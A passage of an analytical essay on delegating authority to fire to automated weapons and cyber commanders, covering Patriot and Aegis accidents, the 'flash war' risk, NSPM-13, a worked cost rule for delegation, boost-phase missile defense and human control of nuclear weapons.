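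The Pentagon was less comfortable with LOCAAS, a small missile designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched the targets in its memory. The Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. This is Work's best evidence, because officials rejected an automatic weapon that had passed its tests.

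Work also compares machines with people. In one analysis of the war in Afghanistan, mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces, and people made most of those mistakes. He blames the loss of Iran Air 655 on the overloaded commanders of *Vincennes*, and thinks that better software for combining their data "might have prevented the incident". The inquiry partly supports him, but its findings are a better reason to let software check people's reports than to let it fire.

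Work does not think a person must be able to intervene at every step. The CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles, and each finds its own target within seconds, so approving each one would take 40 operators. Work fears that if the rules required this, commanders might go back to unguided bombs, which would kill more bystanders. He thinks the human judgment belongs at the start of the attack, and that the person making it must know enough about how the weapon will behave.

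But for most of those eighty years, the weapons were used against targets a person had already picked. There is much less experience with weapons that choose their own targets. CAPTOR was meant for a war with the Soviet Union that never came, and the Navy retired its searching anti-ship missile, a version of the Tomahawk, without ever firing it in combat. Patriot has been used in combat, but Work's essay does not discuss the airmen it killed in 2003. The Army's use of Patriot that year would have violated his own principles, which require commanders to understand what the weapon will do and to act on evidence that it is not working as intended, evidence the Army had from its own tests.

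### The critics' reading of the same weapons

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the opposing case in April 2026, arguing that the old systems were the easy ones. Aegis and Patriot follow written rules, so after an accident engineers can trace why the system fired. A machine-learning model draws its rules from examples, and often nobody can say exactly what those rules are. It may also fail without warning somewhere new. The Pentagon's Maven software, which picks out objects in images, had learned from pictures of Afghanistan and was little use over Ukraine in 2022 until it had learned from images of Ukraine. An enemy can cause such failures on purpose. Researchers have made image software read a stop sign as a speed limit by sticking tape on the sign.

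This is a serious objection to Work's precedents. CAPTOR was safe largely because the deep sea is empty, so its safety record there is little evidence of how safe software would be when looking for vehicles in a town.

The group also thinks that supervision by a human on the loop "collapses" under real conditions. Its main example is the order to ready the launchers before Lieutenant White's death. In Hawley's account, that order also caused the missiles to fire. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could get a waiver, and defensive systems that must fire sooner would be exempt.

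The proposal fits the evidence badly. The five-second figure rests partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers take in a traffic scene. The group says that Patriot operators with ten seconds or less could not really override the machine, so a five-second delay would mostly produce the rubber-stamp approval it objects to, though it does call the delay only a first condition for real oversight. The exemption would presumably cover Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, even though accidents with those systems make up most of the argument.

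Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want a person to approve every choice of target and every engagement. They accept that this takes time, and argue that people use the time to judge better. The rule still makes sense for attacks on targets that are not about to hit anyone. Little is lost by waiting if the target is a parked missile launcher that will still be there in a minute. But when a missile is two kilometres from a ship, waiting for approval would mean losing the ship.

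### Are accidents normal?

Critics also say that the nuclear record was lucky. The theory behind this comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow thought that systems would sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful the people who ran them, if their parts affected one another in ways that nobody foresaw and one failure led to the next before anyone could step in. He called the second property tight coupling.

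Sagan tested this idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. The rival theory held that some organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run dangerous systems almost without error because they put safety first, train constantly, duplicate critical parts and learn from mistakes. Sagan reasoned that if this were true of nuclear forces, their files should hold few close calls, but he found many. He also found that safeguards could cause trouble. In 1962, an alarm at Duluth meant to protect bases from saboteurs sent pilots in Wisconsin running to nuclear-armed jets. The armed forces also learned less than they might have, because units had reasons to keep their mistakes quiet.

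An automatic mode tightens the coupling because it removes the pause between a label on the screen and a shot. The burst that *Jarrett*'s gun fired into *Missouri* resulted from two sensible precautions and is close to a textbook case of Perrow's theory.

None of Sagan's close calls ended in a nuclear explosion, but that is only weak evidence that advance authority was safe. Perhaps the safeguards do deserve the credit, and the theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can count a disaster as proof and a near miss as a warning. But suppose that American commanders held advance authority for thirty years, from the late 1950s to the late 1980s, with a 9.5 percent chance of misuse each year. There would still be a 5 percent chance of getting through all thirty years without an incident (0.905<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the record rules out only very high risks. The conditions for using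 the authority also never arose in those years, so the record is no evidence of how commanders would have behaved under them.

Perrow's theory is more useful as a guide to design. The Army followed the theory's logic, knowingly or not, when it gave Patriot a setting that separates readying the launchers from firing them.

### Flash war

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. Trading programs had reacted to one another's sales faster than people could follow. Feaver and Geers mention that White House officials considered whether a cyber attack had caused the fall and found no evidence of one. The officials could not immediately tell an accident from an attack, even though they were not under fire.

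Scharre fears a military version of the 2010 flash crash, which he calls a "flash war". In a crisis, two navies could each have automatic systems that follow reasonable rules. One system could fire at a drone that has come too close. The other side's system could treat the shot as an attack and fire back, and the fighting could spread before anyone in either capital knew it had begun. In the 2010 crash, an automatic safeguard halted trading in a key futures market for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. No outside authority can impose such a pause on two hostile states.

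Nothing like this appears in the record of Patriot, Aegis or Phalanx. In each accident, one side's system or crew fired, and the firing ended there. Governments then had days to decide what the event meant. Iran did not go to war with the United States over the downing of Flight 655, and the United States did not go to war with Iraq over the attack on the *Stark*.

That is some comfort, though these weapons have hardly been tested against an opponent of the same kind. They have mostly faced missiles and aircraft, and they shoot at whatever is approaching. A Phalanx does not fire at the ship or airfield that launched a missile, so an exchange between two such guns could not escalate. The danger begins when a machine may also strike the launcher. Scharre's scenario therefore depends heavily on whether governments allow automatic systems to return fire at the source of an attack, a choice they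 can still make. Banning this would not remove the risk, since wrongly destroying an aircraft can still anger people, but it would give them time to decide how to respond.

### From nuclear weapons to networks

Feaver and Geers compare predelegation for nuclear war with predelegation for defending computer networks, and find the two alike in three respects and different in two.

| | Nuclear attack in the Cold War | Cyber attack | Effect on the case for advance permission |
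|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes of warning | The final blow can land before anyone sees it | Stronger |
| Surprise | Leaders might be dead at the start | Attackers use flaws that defenders have never seen | Stronger, but conditions are hard to write |
| Specialization | Few people had the training | Few leaders understand the technology | Stronger |
| Attribution | A missile shows where it came from | The attacker may stay unknown | Weaker for retaliation |
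| Impact | Could destroy the country | Often temporary, sometimes reversible | Weaker |

Surprise supports Feaver and Geers's case less than it first appears to. By 2011, antivirus companies were collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, so nobody can list such attacks in advance the way Eisenhower's staff listed examples of a major assault. They conclude that advance permission in cyberspace would have to be looser than nuclear permission and held further down the chain of command. They also warn that the technology changes so fast that a rule may soon be wrong, which is a good argument for giving rules an expiry date.

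They cite Hayden, the former CIA director, on specialization. He said a president can order an air strike on a factory at any time, but a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years of preparation. Leaders who do not follow the technical details may do better to say well beforehand what result they want.

The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on attribution. In 2008 the US military found malicious code on the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence service, perhaps Russian, but could not establish who was responsible. The code had come in on a USB flash drive, so the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide. The ban worked equally well whoever the attacker was, but the military would have had to identify the attacker to retaliate.

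As for impact, Feaver and Geers point out that Americans already put up with constant small attacks, and that governments have responded slowly even to serious ones. Iran may have waited two years to answer Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged its nuclear program.

Feaver and Geers are not quite consistent about speed. In arguing for advance permission, they stress that code travels at close to the speed of light, but in arguing against it, they say that cyber operations move "at human speed", through many steps at which a defender can spot them. Both can be true, because a break-in takes months and the damage at the end takes seconds. Advance permission matters for that last stage, and good defenders may stop an attack before then. But Feaver and Geers were writing in 2017, and this objection to advance permission weakens as attackers automate more of the early steps.

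They end by favoring delegation for defense, and set out what amounts to a ladder of measures:

1. Block the hostile traffic, or discard it before it arrives. Nobody needs to know who sent it, and network administrators already have the authority.
2. Reach into the attacking computer and stop only the malicious process.
3. Shut that computer down.
4. In an extreme case, destroy it physically.

From the second step on, the defender acts on somebody else's machine. The attacker may have hijacked it from an innocent owner, or it may also serve a hospital. Feaver and Geers would let commanders do this without first asking for authorization only if there is no other way to prevent irreparable harm, and they want the attacker identified before any significant retaliation. There is often more time than there seems to be. When the American authorities broke up Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers,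 in 2011, they needed each owner's permission before removing the malware.

The parallel with 1956 is good for the first step, in which a defender blocks traffic on his own network. Any damage he does is mostly at home, as it would have been for Eisenhower's air-defense crews. The parallel gets weaker with every step after that, whatever the operation is called.

### The 2018 delegation of cyber authority

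A year after Feaver and Geers published, the United States delegated cyber authority on a larger scale, and mainly for attack. In August 2018 President Trump signed the classified National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, as saying the memorandum let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for "time-sensitive" operations. CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities* reports that these authorities let the Pentagon approve operations without going to the White House.

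The best-known operation under NSPM-13 cut off the internet access of a Russian "troll farm", an office that spread disinformation, in 2018. No attack was seconds away, and the president was alive, within reach and able to decide in time. The delay came from other departments, which were slow to agree. John Bolton, the national security adviser who promoted the memorandum, complained that the old approval process was "frozen solid" and wanted to remove this delay. The reason for NSPM-13 therefore differs from the reason for giving advance authority to a gun crew or a submarine captain, and evidence that a ship cannot wait 30 seconds does not support the memorandum.

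Feaver and Geers expected cyber commanders to receive advance permission mainly for defense, but warned that it would probably spread to offense because cyber weapons do less harm than nuclear ones. It did later spread to offense.

President Biden's staff reviewed the memorandum in 2022. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, urged him to leave it unchanged, arguing that it let the Pentagon act quickly and so helped deter Russia and others (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher*, 2022). Michael Daniel, who had coordinated cyber policy under President Obama, said the emphasis on speed neglected diplomatic risk (CyberScoop, *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*). Cyber operations often run through privately owned equipment in third countries, and the original memorandum had largely kept the State Department from telling those countries. An allied government whose network had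 carried an attack without its knowledge would have had the same complaint as the West Germans in 1959.

By November 2022 the Pentagon had mostly won. CyberScoop reported that the revised text let the Pentagon keep its main powers but required it to send the White House details of planned operations well in advance, and gave other agencies a formal way to object. The draft then went to Biden; whether he signed it is not public. The arrangement resembles having a human on the loop, because the Pentagon goes ahead unless somebody stops it, but the people with the veto have weeks to read the plan, while the officer beside a Phalanx has seconds to react.

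The Pentagon's supporters said that fast operations against Russian hackers in Ukraine had proved the value of the delegated authority. Outsiders can't check this claim because the sources were anonymous and the operations were secret.

Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited four people in December 2025 who said the White House planned to re-examine the memorandum again. No result seems to have become public. US Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Its commander did not say how many were offensive or how many relied on delegated authority. If even a small share relied on it, the United States used advance permission repeatedly in cyberspace in a single year, while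 its nuclear forces have never used it. The records of those missions would be the best evidence on how commanders behave with such permission, but they are not public.

In a newer memorandum, on 12 August 2026, Trump approved a program that lets American companies take part in cyber operations against foreign criminal gangs but gives them no standing permission. Two officials must approve each operation in writing, and they may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anybody or to count as a use of force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*. A legal analysis, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, finds that the review process resembles NSPM-13's in many respects. Attribution is the likely weak point here too. *President Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive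 Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) quotes Nick Carr of Microsoft as saying that people, including some government agencies, are "regularly and willingly wrong" about who committed important cyber crimes. An official who approves an operation because of a company's mistaken report is in the same position as the admiral in Bahrain who agreed to the attack on Flight 655.

### An illustrative rule

Much of this argument concerns a few quantities, and a simple rule shows how they fit together. The rule and its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that an alarm comes in, and that a commander has settled beforehand whether the crew may fire at once or must ask first. Let

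- *p* be the chance that the attack is real;
- *q* be the chance that asking takes too long;
- *M* be the loss from not firing in time;
- *c* be the share of errors that asking would catch;
- *F* be the loss from a wrong shot.

If the attack is real, asking costs *M* whenever the answer comes too late, an expected loss of *p* × *q* × *M*. If the attack is not real, asking saves *F* whenever the superior notices the mistake, an expected gain of (1 − *p*) × *c* × *F*. Delegating is better than asking when

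*p* × *q* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *F*

Take *q* = 0.8, *M* = 100, *c* = 0.5 and *F* = 200. If *p* is 0.9, the two sides are 72 and 10, and the crew should have permission to fire. If *p* is 0.2, they are 16 and 80, and the crew should ask first. The two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.56. With the same software, a battery can be above that value when few friendly jets are flying and below it when many are, as the Patriot figures from 2003 suggest.

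The rule has an odd consequence for the debate about supervision. If people catch no errors at all (*c* = 0), the right side is zero, and delegation always wins. So Bode and Watts's evidence that operators have little real influence could equally serve someone who wants to remove them. The way out is to notice that the rule leaves out a third choice, which is not to fire. Here are the expected losses from all three, with the same numbers and on the assumption that a shot at a real attacker succeeds:

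| Chance that the attack is real | Fire at once | Ask first | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 160 | 96 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 88 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 82 | 90 |

In the middle row, the rule favors delegating the shot even though nobody should take it. With these numbers, asking is never the best of the three options, whatever *p* is, because the superior is usually too late and misses half of the errors. Asking makes sense only if the superior is quick and knows something the crew does not. If *q* were 0.2 and *c* were 0.95, the loss from asking in the middle row would fall from 88 to 16, far below the loss from either alternative. A better data link to a headquarters that can see the friendly aircraft might therefore do more good than any change in who holds the authority.

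Above all, the rule omits escalation. It treats *F* as a fixed price, but a wrong shot can start a war, and how likely that is depends on the other side's rules as well. Suppose that each wrong shot has a 2 percent chance of starting a war whose cost is 100,000. That adds 2,000 to *F*. The right side at *p* = 0.9 rises from 10 to 110, and a clear case for delegating becomes a case for asking. (Failing to stop a real attack can widen a war too, which raises *M*. The sum can go either way, but whoever does it has to include both.)

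The rule also assumes that somebody knows *p*. Captain Rogers would have put it high. An enemy can raise or lower it with decoys or false signals. The rule treats each alarm separately, although one fault can cause many at once.

### Shooting at a missile in its first minutes

Golden Dome, the American missile-defense program, would need advance permission more than any earlier system. Trump ordered it on 27 January 2025, under the name Iron Dome for America, and said in May that it would be working by the end of his term. The order includes interceptors in orbit that would destroy missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A missile is easy to see then and has not yet released its warheads or decoys, but the phase is short. The table gives a rough time budget, using Blair's estimate that a satellite sees the plume after a minute and assuming an interceptor 500 km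 away that averages 5 km/s.

| | Solid-fuel missile | Liquid-fuel missile |
|---|---|---|
| Engine burns for about | 180 s | 240 s |
| Until a satellite sees the plume | 60 s | 60 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 100 s | 100 s |
| Left for everything else | 20 s | 80 s |

"Everything else" includes working out the missile's path and choosing an interceptor. In Blair's sequence for a nuclear attack, the President begins to deliberate at minute 10, at least six minutes after the missile's engines burn out, so he cannot approve a boost-phase shot. In the better case, an officer might approve it if he already has the authority and is watching the right screen. In the worse case, a person could do little more than leave the system on. A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that a human operator is always in the loop. If the official meant that a person approves each shot, a boost-phase system could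 hardly comply.

So *q* is close to 1, and *M* could be a city, though later layers of defense would get another chance at whatever the first one missed. Both values strongly favor delegation, but *p* is very low. Rockets that carry satellites also rise on a bright plume, and Soviet, Russian and Chinese ones have done so more than 3,000 times since 1957 without any being an attack. Statistically, that record puts the chance that the next one is an attack below about 0.1 percent. Even if losing a city counted a hundred times as much as wrongly destroying a foreign rocket, with *q* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, delegation would require a *p* of at least 0.5 percent under the rule.

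Designers can reduce the risk that an automatic defense mistakes a space launch for an attack. Most space rockets leave from known sites, and twenty launches at once from missile fields would be very hard to mistake for anything but an attack. A president could also keep the automatic mode off until a crisis, as Soviet leaders meant to do with Perimeter. A single launch from an unexpected place by a country with few missiles would be hard to identify, but it is also the kind of attack such a defense has the best chance of stopping.

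A mistake would be more dangerous than in older air defense. Nuclear air-defense weapons would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, but a boost-phase interceptor strikes over or near the country that launched the rocket, which puts it with offensive weapons despite its defensive purpose. A mistaken shot could kill a crew, since Russian and Chinese rockets sometimes carry people. A government that lost a rocket this way in a crisis might also take it for the start of a larger attack. The rule leaves out this danger, which may be the largest of all.

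An interceptor meant to protect one continent by hitting a target over another would not fit easily into the Pentagon's exemption for local defense, so it should normally have to go through the senior review.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Golden Dome's interceptors are not meant to carry nuclear warheads, so they fall outside the one area where governments have made explicit promises about human control. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on that commitment in government, says in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that it echoed existing American policy, which keeps the decision from machines. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration had promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing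 and executing" a president's decision. Congress added a statement of policy to the defense act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action.

These commitments would have changed little in the Cold War. Eisenhower's instructions would have complied with them, because a general would still have made the decision. Perimeter, as its engineers describe it, would also have complied. Only the fully automatic version that the General Staff reportedly rejected would clearly have broken them. The statement by Biden and Xi addresses whether a person decides, but not how senior that person is, how far in advance they decide, or how much they know.

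That matters because officials describe a captain who switches on an automatic mode for conventional weapons as exercising human judgment. By the same reasoning, a president who switched on an automatic nuclear system in a crisis could claim to have made the decision himself. Congress's wording is harder to get around because it calls for human action when the order is carried out, not only when the president gives it. But it is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition. The Lima statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It is useful mainly because each government would be embarrassed to be caught acting against a position it has taken in public.

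Dumbacher thinks the greater danger comes earlier, from AI that feeds wrong information into warning and command systems. A president with seven minutes to deliberate would have full legal control but would depend almost entirely on information from his staff and their equipment, much as Rogers did. The 2022 review at least covered this stage, with the word "informing". A president who doubts the warning can still wait for the first explosion, which neither a frigate's captain nor the operator of a boost-phase interceptor can do.
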